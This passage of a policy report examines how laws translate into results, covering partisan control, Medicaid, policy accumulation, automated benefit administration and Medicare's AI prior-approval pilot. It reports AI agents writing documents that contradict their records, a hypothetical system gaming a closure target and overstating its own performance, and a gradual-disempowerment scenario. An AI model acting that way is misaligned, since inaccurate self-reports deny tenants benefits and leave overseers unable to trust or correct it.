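or 3.5 per cent of a standard deviation. In Dynes and Holbein's main test of a single chamber or governorship, the typical estimate could rule out only effects beyond about −5.5 or +6.7 per cent, so they would probably have missed it. If unemployment has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the missed effect would be 0.07 points, or 3,500 people in a workforce of five million.

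Dynes and Holbein still found no effect in a more precise version of the analysis, which looked at changes in conditions and had typical limits of −1.9 and +2.6 per cent. Limited statistical power therefore does not fully explain the lack of a finding, and strong effects are unlikely for most of the conditions they examined, at least within the two to four years between elections.

Many policies need longer than that. A reform that helps six-year-olds learn to read can't raise the share of adults with a high school diploma for at least a decade. Dynes and Holbein looked up to eight years ahead and found no effects, but they urge caution about those results because control of a state often changes again in the meantime.

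The choice of conditions also matters. Dynes and Holbein include inflation, which is a poor test of whether state laws work because it depends mainly on national monetary policy. They had good reason to include it, though, since voters appear to blame governors for it. On other subjects, the parties may achieve similar results through different policies. Dynes and Holbein give the example of abortion, which Republicans might reduce by restricting clinics and Democrats by making contraception easier to get.

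Comparing conditions under the two parties can miss the influence of public opinion. If voters in a state became much more worried about crime, both parties might respond, and crime might fall equally under either. The comparison would then show no effect of party control, even though voters had a large effect. Dynes and Holbein doubt that fear of voters explains their results, because the parties enact different laws. Those differences rule out complete convergence, but both parties could still follow public opinion on the conditions voters care about most.

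### Health insurance

The political scientist Jacob Grumbach looked at 16 policy areas separately instead of combining them. In Niskanen Center's *Do Democrats and Republicans Get Different Results?* (2019), a podcast with Grumbach and Holbein, he reports that policy had increasingly divided along party lines in all of them except education and criminal justice. Party control was also associated with an actual outcome, the share of people who had health insurance.

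Grumbach's results help explain why Dynes and Holbein found so little. Much of their list covers schools and crime, where he would not expect the parties to produce different results. He also points out that party labels used to be a poor guide to policy. Alabama had a segregationist Democrat, George Wallace, as governor into the 1980s, and New York had elected a liberal Republican, Nelson Rockefeller. Dynes and Holbein checked whether party effects had grown over time and found no sign that they had, but their main list of conditions does not include insurance coverage.

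Insurance coverage follows the law closely because the government can provide it directly. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states choose whether to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Most Democratic-led states expanded it in 2014, while many Republican-led states refused, even though the federal government paid nearly the whole cost of expansion. By 2023 about 14 per cent of people under 65 had no insurance in the states that had not expanded Medicaid, compared with under 8 per cent in those that had. Part of this gap existed before the expansion.

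Insurance is a delivered output, though, and people want it mainly for their health and finances. In 2008 Oregon had more applicants for Medicaid than places, so it held a lottery, which let researchers test how coverage affected both. Over about two years, coverage almost eliminated catastrophic medical bills and reduced depression, but researchers found no clear improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

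The lottery study was probably too small to detect any effect on deaths. Sarah Miller, Norman Johnson and Laura Wherry (2021) later linked survey answers to death records for a much larger group and estimated that the 2014 expansion reduced deaths among low-income people aged 55 to 64 by about 9 per cent. The same decision changed who was insured almost immediately and clearly affected household finances within two years, but its effect on deaths took far more data to find.

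### The responsiveness trap

Adam, Hurka and colleagues (2019) argue in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that responsiveness and transmission, which this report has so far treated separately, are connected, because an office's ability to deliver depends on how much the legislature asks of it. Democratic governments answer demands by adopting new policies and seldom abolish old ones, so policies pile up. The legislature gets the credit for each new law, while the agencies that must apply it often receive too little extra money or staff.

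Adam and colleagues do not recommend mass deregulation, because many of the accumulated rules have made air and water cleaner and protected people from poverty. Their concern is that governments add rules faster than they can support them. They describe three ways in which this does harm:

- Public debate turns from policy to political tactics, because the policies have become too complicated for most television programmes to explain.
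- Agencies fall behind and apply some rules while neglecting others.
- Evaluators struggle to work out which of many overlapping policies is having an effect, and their heavily qualified findings are less likely to change politicians' minds.

The second problem can grow over time. Suppose the work that laws create for a benefits office rises by 4 per cent a year and the office's capacity rises by 1 per cent. After 20 years, the work will have grown by 119 per cent and the capacity by 22 per cent, so an office that could just manage at the start will be able to do only 56 per cent of what the law requires.

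Suppose the effect of opinion on laws doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the effect of laws on payments halves from 0.6 to 0.3. The effect of opinion on payments, which is the product of the two, stays at 0.24. An index of laws would show progress, even though voters have no more influence over payments than before.

The group measures accumulation by counting combinations of a target and an instrument. A limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations counts as one policy, and a tax on the same emissions as another. The count makes countries comparable, but it gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a national pension, so it is only a rough guide to how much work agencies have.

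The political scientist Christoph Knill, a co-author of the book, has since led a study of social and environmental policy in 25 countries. *When policies pile up* (Goltings, 2026) reports that policies accumulated in both fields in every country. Scandinavian countries usually matched new policies with the means to apply them, but in Italy and France policies tended to accumulate faster than agencies could manage.

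These differences suggest that the trap is avoidable. Knill attributes them to how closely the people who write policies work with those who apply them. In *Balancing Trade-Offs between Policy Responsiveness and Effectiveness*, Knill, Steinbacher and Steinebach (2020) describe two ways this connection could help. If agencies can report problems with existing rules, ministries will write better ones that need fewer corrections. If ministries have to pay for staff and training, they will think harder before adding a rule. Knill and his co-authors expect policies to outgrow capacity fastest where both safeguards are missing.

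In *Sustaining statehood* (2020), Knill and colleagues turn this idea into six indicators, such as whether ministries consult agencies and who bears the administrative costs, and rate each one low, medium or high. Using data on 21 wealthy democracies over more than 40 years, the group reported in 2023 that the gap between policies and capacity was smaller where such links were stronger.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from comparing countries that also differ in wealth, trust and the quality of their civil servants. Something else may give a well-run country both close links and enough staff. Knill, Steinebach and Dionys Zink have also studied what they call *policy triage*, in which officials at overloaded agencies decide which duties to carry out fully, which to postpone and which to neglect. Lipsky's clerks make the same choices among individual clients. When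 agencies make them among whole laws, a statute that voters demanded last year may take staff away from one they demanded ten years ago.

### Where laws predict results

A government's decisions best indicate results when it can produce those results itself, in a few steps, and nobody else can easily offset them. Policies differ in how fully the law is delivered and in how much delivery changes conditions.

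| Kind of policy | From law to delivery | From delivery to conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments, such as pension increases | Close | Close for income |
| Benefits that people must claim | Depends on take-up and staff | Depends on how prices respond |
| Public health insurance | Close where the state enrols people readily | Close for medical bills, slower for health |
| Bans on a service | Close for licensed providers | Looser if people can go elsewhere |
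| Schools, inspections and local projects | Varies widely | Slow |
| Growth, inflation and crime | Depends on the measure adopted | Weak or hard to detect between elections |

Pension increases are the easiest to carry through from law to results. Each January the US Social Security Administration raises payments using a formula set in law, and existing pensioners don't have to apply. The Census Bureau estimated that Social Security kept 27.6 million people out of poverty in 2023. By contrast, about one in five people who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, do not receive it, mostly because they do not claim it. The housing benefit would also miss eligible people who do not claim it.

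Banning an activity in some states may not reduce it nationally. After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, clinics in states with near-total bans stopped providing abortions in almost all cases. But the number provided nationally rose to just over one million in 2023, about 10 per cent more than in 2020, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which studies reproductive health. Many women travelled to other states, and appointments by phone or video became more common. A dataset of state laws would therefore be a rather poor basis for estimating how many abortions took place, although it would predict fairly well where clinics operated.

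The link between laws or budgets and results can weaken within a few years, even if it was close, as the withheld American grants show, or become much stronger, as it did in Uganda. Researchers who use laws as a stand-in for results therefore need to check payments or services from time to time. For pensions an occasional check may be enough. But when a benefit depends on overworked staff judging each claim, only the payment files can show how much of their legal entitlement tenants received.

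## How automated administration could separate results from decisions

Automated administration is the use of software, including AI, to decide or process individual cases under public rules. When software takes over most of the work of a benefits office, fewer people are involved in turning the law into payments to tenants, and the software's designers gain influence over the law's effects. Researchers disagree about whether this will strengthen or weaken the link between laws and results.

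### Elections that continue while influence shrinks

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate decisions to replace human workers with AI, even if no AI system ever rebels. In its account, states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, and those people can refuse. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI came to do most of the work and produce most of the tax revenue, an ordinary democracy might start to resemble an oil state.

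In the milder of the two scenarios, crime and petty corruption fall, and public services become more efficient. People still vote and politicians still pass laws, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. AI systems also carry out much of the legislation. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar future more bluntly, but supports it only with a numerical simulation.

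The scenario weakens the link between opinion and results in two places. If AI advice shapes bills more than voters' wishes do, laws will stop following opinion, and an index of laws should eventually show this. If AI systems apply laws in ways legislators did not intend, payments and arrears can stop following opinion even while laws still do. This second failure is decoupling in the strict sense, and an index of laws would not show it.

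Kulveit and colleagues suggest three kinds of political indicator for detecting a loss of influence.

| Proposed indicator | Stage it observes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How complex legislation is, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Enacted decisions | Whether the law reaches anyone |
| How large a role AI plays in policymaking, legal processes and the security forces | Work before the decision (policymaking) and mostly after it (courts and police) | Whether the AI does what voters want |
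| How well democratic mechanisms influence outcomes | The whole chain, from preferences to conditions | Which link has failed |

Only the last of these indicators measures influence in Nagel's sense. A complicated law can follow public opinion closely, and an office that hands every claim to software could pay tenants more reliably than before. Kulveit and colleagues do not say how to calculate the last indicator, and they list as an open question how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Better public services would not settle that question, since people could be getting them through luck in Barry's sense.

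### From the clerk to the programmer

Lipsky's overworked officials made policy by how they handled individual cases. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe what happened to such officials in the Netherlands when computers arrived. Before then, the staff who awarded student grants knew many applicants personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

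By the early 1980s these officials did little more than accept or reject decisions that a computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. Traffic fines were automated in 1990. Until then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine.

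After the clerks lost their discretion, designers, legal staff and IT experts still had to turn the law into exact instructions. They chose the definitions, gave vague terms a precise meaning and decided which databases to connect. Bovens and Zouridis call the result a *system-level bureaucracy* and regard these experts as its new policymakers, even though they never handle a case. In the student grant system, the designers based the algorithm for travel expenses on an interpretation of the rules that an administrative court did not accept.

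*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the change had gone much further. Computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year. Programmers had added to both systems for so long that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. The argument applies to large agencies that make routine decisions under detailed rules, which would include a housing benefit office, but much less to schools or social work.

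### Agents that use discretion themselves

The Dutch computers followed instructions that people had written. An AI *agent*, a language model that can open files, write documents and take other steps without someone specifying each one, has more room to choose. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) argues that an algorithm does not itself exercise discretion, and that the danger is that automation removes judgement that legislators and the public expect officials to use. The argument fits a program that compares a tenant's income with a limit, but it fits less well when an agent is told to look through the week's claims and see what needs doing. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an agent that only compiles evidence makes small discretionary decisions about what to include and how to present it.

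In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) tested what agents do with this freedom. They built folders of records for four public services: a city's participatory budget, hospital ward planning, a college course catalogue and the monitoring of waterways. Each folder contained unfinished business, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data, and the records showed how to resolve it correctly. Ten models completed 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps each. In three-quarters of the runs, the instructions were open-ended, for example "Do what you want." In the rest, the agent had to write a short summary of the files.

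| Instructions | Runs in which the agent read the records | Runs in which it produced a document or set itself a task |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| Summarise the files | 50.0% | 86.0% |

Under open-ended instructions, the agents did very little besides read. When given a definite task, they produced something without having read the records in at least 36 per cent of runs (86 minus 50). Kozachek and Srivastava later tried the more natural instruction to look at the files and see what needed doing, and most models behaved much as they had under the open-ended instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception. It worked on some of the unfinished business in 87 per cent of its runs but wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35 per cent.

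These percentages are a poor guide to what an agency would get today. The main test used models such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open models, all well behind the best of late 2026. The agents also had no way to ask questions, although in about a third of the open-ended runs they stated they needed an instruction.

The differences between models may matter more for future systems. Given the same open-ended instructions, the share of runs that produced anything ranged from zero for one model to 90 per cent for another. An agency that switched models could therefore change how much work gets done without anyone amending a rule. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It counted documents that contradicted the records as failures and picked one of the least productive models because that model had written no such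 documents. A university that cared more about volume might have chosen a more productive model.

Public bodies are adopting these tools before anyone has a good way to test them. In a British survey that Kozachek and Srivastava cite, 45 per cent of public-service professionals reported that people in their area of work used generative AI, while 32 per cent reported clear guidance on it. The Urban Institute, an American think tank, published a playbook on AI agents for state and local governments in September 2026 (Levinson 2026, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*). Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers presenting tests for agents and found that none met all their criteria for public-sector use, which include realistic tasks and measures of cost and fairness.

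### Four ways to change what tenants receive

Suppose software handles most claims when the housing benefit rises from $400 to $500 a month. The software could change what tenants get in at least four ways while the legal benefit stays at $500.

One way this could happen is when a programmer translates the law into code. The statute might cover tenants with a monthly income below $2,000 without specifying whether that means last month's income or the average over a year. Both readings are reasonable and nobody voted on either, but the programmer has to pick one. A hotel worker who earns $3,000 a month for half the year and $800 a month for the other half has an average monthly income of $1,900. If the program uses the average, she receives the benefit all year, and the increase is worth $1,200 to her. If it uses last month's income, she receives the benefit for six months, and the increase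 is worth $600.

A measure based on decisions would record the same $100 increase under both readings. A measure based on conditions might show a difference in seasonal workers' debts, but not that a line of code had caused it. The code can also stay the same after the law changes. Zouridis and colleagues found decision rules built into online forms. If the legislature later raised the income limit to $2,200 and nobody updated the form, a tenant earning $2,100 would still be unable to apply, so the amendment would not affect her.

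Some governments plan to use AI before the programming starts, when officials turn a statute into detailed regulations. PYMNTS's *Government by AI* (2026) reports that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations in minutes rather than months or years. Drafting also requires somebody to decide what a vague phrase means.

Software can also change who gets paid by demanding more proof from some tenants. Suppose it gives each claim a fraud score and holds back any claim above a cutoff until the tenant sends more documents. Suppose also that a high cutoff holds back 5 per cent of valid claims and a lower one holds back 20 per cent. If half of the tenants affected never send the documents, lowering the cutoff reduces the share of valid claims that the office pays from 97.5 to 90 per cent. Thresholds that appear neutral can also single out particular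 groups. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

Americans miss out on more than $140 billion a year in federal benefits they qualify for, partly because the paperwork is too hard, according to *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Ramos, 2026). Ramos observes that AI could make claiming easier, but a significant share of government AI is used to detect fraud and rule-breaking instead.

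A measure based on decisions would not register a lower fraud cutoff, because the agency can change the cutoff without a vote. But it would register demands for proof that legislators write into the law, as they have with work requirements for Medicaid. Legislators may then have intended the lower payments, and the software would be carrying out their decision. A measure based on conditions would show the effect of the lower cutoff only if enough tenants fell behind on their rent. The increase in late rent might be too small to see in a city's average, even if it was severe among people without a written lease.

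Pursuing a measured target can do more damage. Suppose the agency pays a contractor according to the share of claims it closes within ten days. Of every 1,000 claims, 700 arrive complete and 300 lack documents. In each group, 80 per cent of applicants qualify. Staff used to write to people about missing documents. This took weeks, so they closed only 70 per cent of claims on time, but they eventually paid all 800 people who qualified. The contractor's software rejects every incomplete claim on the tenth day. It closes every claim on time but pays only the 560 qualified applicants whose claims arrived complete.

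Neither the contractor nor the software has to break a rule for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a whole system can drift away from what people want even while each AI in it does what its operators specified. They quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in 2019 that machine learning would increase our ability to "get what we can measure". Ordinary software carries the same risk, since Zouridis and colleagues found that managers of automated agencies checked only how many cases the system processed.

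An index of decisions would show no change. If the legislature had itself enacted the ten-day target because voters were angry about delays, the index would record a success. But rent arrears should rise among the 240 people who lost the benefit. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as higher rents.

Finally, the system that decides claims may also report on its own performance. When the software rejects those 240 tenants, it records them as not qualifying. If the agency uses the same records to calculate what share of qualifying tenants it pays, it will get 100 per cent (560 out of 560), when the true figure is 70 per cent. An agent that writes the agency's annual report could introduce further errors, as some of Kozachek and Srivastava's agents did when they cited budget figures that differed from the files.

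A measure based on decisions would again show no problem, and so would the agency's payment files, which are normally a good check on a statute. A measure based on conditions would reveal the problem only if its figures came from outside the agency, such as from a household survey or the courts that hear eviction cases. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, expects that agencies whose incentives stay the same will use AI to produce better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. Nick Caputo, a law and AI scholar whose optimism Broughel was criticising, agrees that agencies need the right incentives but is more hopeful about what AI could do once they have them.

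### How software could bring results closer to the law

Human officials already interpret vague terms, ask for one more document, chase targets and write flattering reports about themselves. Forty clerks may also interpret the same term in forty different ways, whereas software applies one interpretation to everyone. Software also ignores things an official might notice, such as who came by car. Despite their concerns, Bovens and Zouridis write that one may regard the automated agency as "the zenith of legal rational authority", because what it does can match what the legislature enacts. Bovens and Zouridis cite research on similar agencies that found much better legal decisions where software supported officials fully. Most errors occurred where it supported them only partly and they trusted it too much.

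Software could also remove the bottleneck at the benefits office, which passed on an average of only $30 of the $100 increase. A system that paid every qualifying household at both rates would pass on all $100. It might not need applications. When a child is born in the Netherlands, the child benefit agency gets the details from the municipality's register and prepares a claim for the parents to check. The payment changes automatically when the child turns 6 and 12. A housing benefit that drew on tax and tenancy records in the same way could reach people who qualify but never apply.

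Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could put new rules into practice almost instantly and apply them more consistently than people do. Officials who disliked a new benefit would have no way to delay it. The two sides agree on this but value it differently, because Kulveit and colleagues think officials' ability to refuse orders helps keep governments tied to human interests. That ability reduces voters' influence when a clerk obstructs a benefit they chose, but it may protect their influence when a clerk refuses an unlawful order.

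Automation could also make influence easier to measure, because researchers could calculate part of what would have happened under a different law. If the agency keeps logs and its program always gives the same answer to the same claim, researchers can run last month's claims through it twice, once with the old rate and once with the new one. The difference shows how the law changed payments to those applicants, but not whether it changed how many people applied. This works best for what Rystrøm and colleagues call hand-coded systems, in which people write the rules, because an agent may handle the same claim differently on different days. Hand-coded systems are also usually traceable, although one with thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow.

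Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America* and founded a fund for government reform, has been one of the main advocates of using AI to close the implementation gap. In Statecraft's *how to actually implement a policy*, she compares American government to a waterfall. A law flows down from the legislature through agencies that add regulations and guidance, and it reaches the people it is meant to help only at the bottom. In ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, she discusses her favourite example of how rules accumulate, New Jersey's unemployment insurance, which has 7,119 pages of active regulations yet may have to handle 10 or 20 times as many claims as usual in a crisis.

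The interviewer estimates that sorting through those pages by hand would take tens of thousands of hours. AI makes the task far easier, and Pahlka thinks it could also help people ask whether each rule serves the programme's purpose. But it cannot supply the political will to repeal rules, and she expects resistance because almost every bad rule benefits somebody. In an essay for the Niskanen Center, she argues that any recovery in the state's capacity to act will have to involve AI.

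She also argues that governments now take so long to carry out a law that people react to the policies of two administrations ago, and politicians seldom face consequences for harmful ones. If tenants received the higher benefit within weeks, they could judge it at the next election. This would strengthen the link between results and votes, as well as the link between laws and results.

### Who controls the system

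The two sides agree on much of what software can do but disagree about who will set its targets, who can change them, and how quickly people will discover mistakes.

Pahlka wants legislatures to set a goal and give agencies much more freedom over how to reach it, which she calls outcomes-driven legislation. But she acknowledges that legislators often agree on a programme's rules because they cannot agree on its goal. One may support a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms and another to keep costs down. Similarly, legislators who pass a housing benefit may disagree about whether it matters more to reduce arrears or to prevent fraud. Software that scores claims for fraud still needs a cutoff. If the law doesn't set one, an official, a contractor or the company that supplies the model will settle a question that the legislature avoided. Automation is therefore most likely to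 strengthen voters' influence where legislators are clear about what they want.

As Zouridis and colleagues point out, ministers and senior managers keep the formal power to change the system. In practice, they depend on what engineers propose. At the Dutch agency that collects fines, a small group of developers in a separate building regularly suggests changes to the software. Managers make the final decision, but the developers influence much of what happens. Links between agencies also make changes harder, because altering one agency's system can stop another's from working.

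Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament review how agencies translate laws into software, that agencies publish their decision trees, and that hardship clauses let people ask for an exception. These remedies suit rules that people have written down, but publishing the code would reveal less about an AI agent, whose choices depend on a model that nobody programmed rule by rule. Pahlka warns that safeguards that sound sensible on paper can become insurmountable barriers in a cautious and overburdened agency. Reviewing every change in advance could keep a harmful rule out of the system, but it could also delay the removal of one already there.

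Software repeats a mistake in every similar case, so it matters how quickly someone discovers it. The repetition can make the mistake easier to notice, since a court or a journalist may spot that an agency has rejected everyone without a signed lease, while scattered errors by individual clerks look like bad luck. But the Dutch systems relied on citizens to report errors, and the process for correcting a record did not always work well. By the time someone reported an error, other agencies had often reused the faulty data. Some of the software could not properly reverse a past decision, so staff could only attach a note saying it was wrong.

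Losses from a software fault can grow much faster than the time taken to fix it. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 240 tenants every month, each of whom should receive $500 a month from then on. If the agency finds and fixes the fault after one month, tenants have lost $120,000. After 18 months, 4,320 tenants have lost a total of about $20.5 million, which is 171 times as much, because those rejected earlier keep losing money while more are rejected each month.

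## What automated programmes have done to the link between rules and results

Software faults have deprived people of benefits, but automation has also brought more money to people entitled to it. The evidence comes from a Medicare pilot and Medicaid enrolment in the United States, a debt-collection scheme in Australia and large randomized trials in India. Only the Medicare pilot was designed around AI. The other programmes ran mostly on fixed rules, databases and fingerprint readers, so they are a better guide to ordinary software than to AI agents that use judgement.

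### Advance approval in Medicare

Medicare, which insures Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people, does not cover medically unnecessary care. But traditional Medicare, the part the government runs directly, has seldom made doctors ask for approval before treating someone. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year pilot of prior approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

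Under the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, private technology companies use AI to review 13 kinds of service. A doctor can request approval in advance (*prior authorization*) or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Only a licensed clinician can issue a final refusal.

The services include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and some knee operations for arthritis. Researchers generally regard them as low-value care, meaning they do most patients little good, although some may benefit. The Lown Institute's *Overuse costs Medicare billions. Will WISeR be the fix we need?* estimates that in 2022 Medicare spent $5.8 billion on 31 low-value services that were more likely to harm patients than help them. Fewer procedures could therefore be good for patients.

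The notice that launched the WISeR pilot stated that it would not change Medicare payment or coverage, and CMS lists an existing coverage rule for each service. But GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) concluded that the notice effectively gave the WISeR companies the power to decide claims for these services. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, but pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. GAO found that these changes could affect which claims succeed, and that CMS should therefore have submitted the notice to Congress before it took effect.

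The pilot was a formal decision by the executive branch, so a dataset of statutes would leave it out. A dataset of coverage rules would show no change. Congress has let the pilot continue. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* (Hanson, 2026), published in Newsweek, reports that the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee has twice approved a ban on funding it, but neither became law.

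Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first estimate of the pilot's effect in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. They compared use of the targeted services in the six states with use elsewhere, before the pilot and during its first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) reports the raw changes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
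|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but postponed | −2% | +5% |

Neprash and Barnett estimated that the pilot reduced injections by about 15 per cent and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. If something else had made doctors in these states more cautious, use of the postponed services should have fallen too, but it did not change significantly.

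The health records cover patients with any kind of insurance, but only patients in traditional Medicare needed approval. If those patients received half of the injections and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15 per cent fall overall would mean a 30 per cent fall among them. The effect also faded between the first quarter and the second. Doctors may have learned how to document their requests, or patients may have postponed treatment rather than given it up.

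Neprash and Barnett could not separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorization, because the comparison states had neither. Human reviewers asking for the same paperwork might have reduced procedures just as much. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, said it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained after suing CMS. If injections fell in Ohio during that period, that would suggest the paperwork alone deterred doctors.

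### Delays, denials and pay

The EFF records show that one request waited 83 days, although CMS wanted an answer within 72 hours. They also show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of over 800 pages, including letters in which CMS challenged four of the six contractors. According to Hanson, New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in February, and Arizona's had sent no decision letters at all.

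The contractors blamed a rushed start, and CMS pressed them to fix the problems. Other difficulties may come from the pilot's design. A background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) reports that contractors often met the three-day deadline by refusing a request, which forced the doctor to submit it again. The contractor in the earlier housing benefit example similarly closed every incomplete claim on time.

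CMS does not pay companies for refusals that patients overturn on appeal, and it reduces the pay of companies with poor quality scores. But EFF found that this reduction is only 5 to 10 per cent.

Some patients clearly faced more trouble. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, Tahir (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he did not know on his first trip that he needed approval. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses a claim, so they are not neutral sources. Hanson points out that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

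Without that information, nobody can tell whether WISeR has brought payments closer to Medicare's rules. Suppose that 30 of every 100 procedures used to break the rules, and that the pilot prevents 20 procedures. If all 20 would have broken the rules, the share of the remaining procedures that comply rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent. If the 20 are a random selection, the share stays at 70 per cent, and 14 patients lose care that Medicare covers. The number of procedures falls by 20 in both cases, so to tell them apart, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of the refusals, as well as cases in which doctors never asked for approval.

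The pilot is small so far. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) estimates that about 207,500 people in the six states received a targeted service in 2024, out of 6.4 million in traditional Medicare there. KFF expects a separate change to save far more money. In 2024 skin substitutes, which doctors use on severe wounds, accounted for 83 per cent of spending on the targeted services. In January 2026 CMS cut its payment for most of them from an average of $1,470 per square centimetre to $127.28 nationwide, and it expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 per cent. CMS sets that price itself, so the new rule changes payments directly, without anyone having to judge whether a patient needs treatment.

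### Medicaid's eligibility systems

In Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, the main question is who gets insurance at all. States run the programme under federal rules, and most hire contractors to build or run the computer systems that determine eligibility. The consulting firm Deloitte has the largest share of this business. KFF Health News reports that state officials and Deloitte turn policy choices into code in private, and that it can take a lawsuit to find out who caused a fault.

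In 2021 Florida passed a law giving new mothers 12 months of Medicaid coverage after birth. In May 2024 Mandi Rokx, who had a three-month-old baby, received a letter warning that both of them would lose coverage at the end of the month. KFF Health News' *Florida’s Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024) traces such cases to a glitch in the state's system, revealed by testimony in a class action. Rokx got her coverage back after asking a legal aid group for help. Its lawyers could often solve the problem by contacting the state agency's top lawyer, but few Floridians know this is possible.

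Other states have had similar problems:

- In Texas, GAO found that system errors had removed about 100,000 eligible people, as KFF Health News reported in the same investigation.
- In Tennessee, a new system filled in an address where DiJuana Davis, a mother of five, had never lived. The state sent her paperwork there, and the family went without insurance for nearly two months. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had unlawfully ended coverage for thousands of people.
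- In Michigan, the state refused Marie Noon, a disabled former bank manager, in 2025 because of a system error. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, report that it took months to reverse the decision.

Federal rules require states to try to renew each person's coverage using data they already hold. In 2023 CMS discovered that 30 states were checking whole households rather than individuals. A child who still qualified could lose coverage because a parent no longer did, or because a parent had not returned a form. CMS made the states correct this, and nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, were due to get their coverage back.

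These figures don't show that software makes more mistakes than caseworkers. Caseworkers using paper systems also lost forms and misread rules, and nobody ran the old and new systems side by side. Even the Texas error affected fewer than 2 per cent of the state's roughly 6 million Medicaid members, so it might not have shown up in statistics on the state's health. But one mistake in coding the rule for new mothers can affect new mothers across the state, rather than only the clients of a caseworker who misunderstands it.

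### Checking who works

States now need these systems to do more. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires many adults on Medicaid to spend at least 80 hours a month on work, training, education or community service. States must apply the rule by January 2027 unless they get an extension, so their contractors have been rebuilding systems that already had faults. *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three Democratic senators called for stricter federal standards for those contractors.

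Arkansas introduced a work requirement for Medicaid in 2018 and made people report their hours through a website that closed overnight. About 18,000 people lost coverage within months, before a judge stopped the programme. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents and estimated that more than 95 per cent of the people it targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt. They found no increase in employment. Democratic senators on the Senate Finance Committee (2025) wrote in a letter that Georgia had spent $91 million on a tracking system, or $13,000 for each person enrolled, which implies that only about 7,000 people had joined.

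The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that the national requirement will leave about 5 million more people uninsured by 2034. That figure includes both people who do not meet the requirement and people who meet it but lose their insurance anyway, so it does not measure a failure of implementation.

The quality of the software could determine whether more people lose coverage wrongly or because they fail the requirement. Suppose a state applies the rule to 500,000 adults, of whom 480,000 comply or are exempt. Its system confirms 80 per cent of those 480,000 from wage records and other data, and the state asks the remaining 96,000 for proof. If half of them never send it, 48,000 people lose coverage wrongly, more than twice the 20,000 who fail the requirement. If the system confirmed 95 per cent and half of the rest still sent no proof, 12,000 would lose coverage wrongly.

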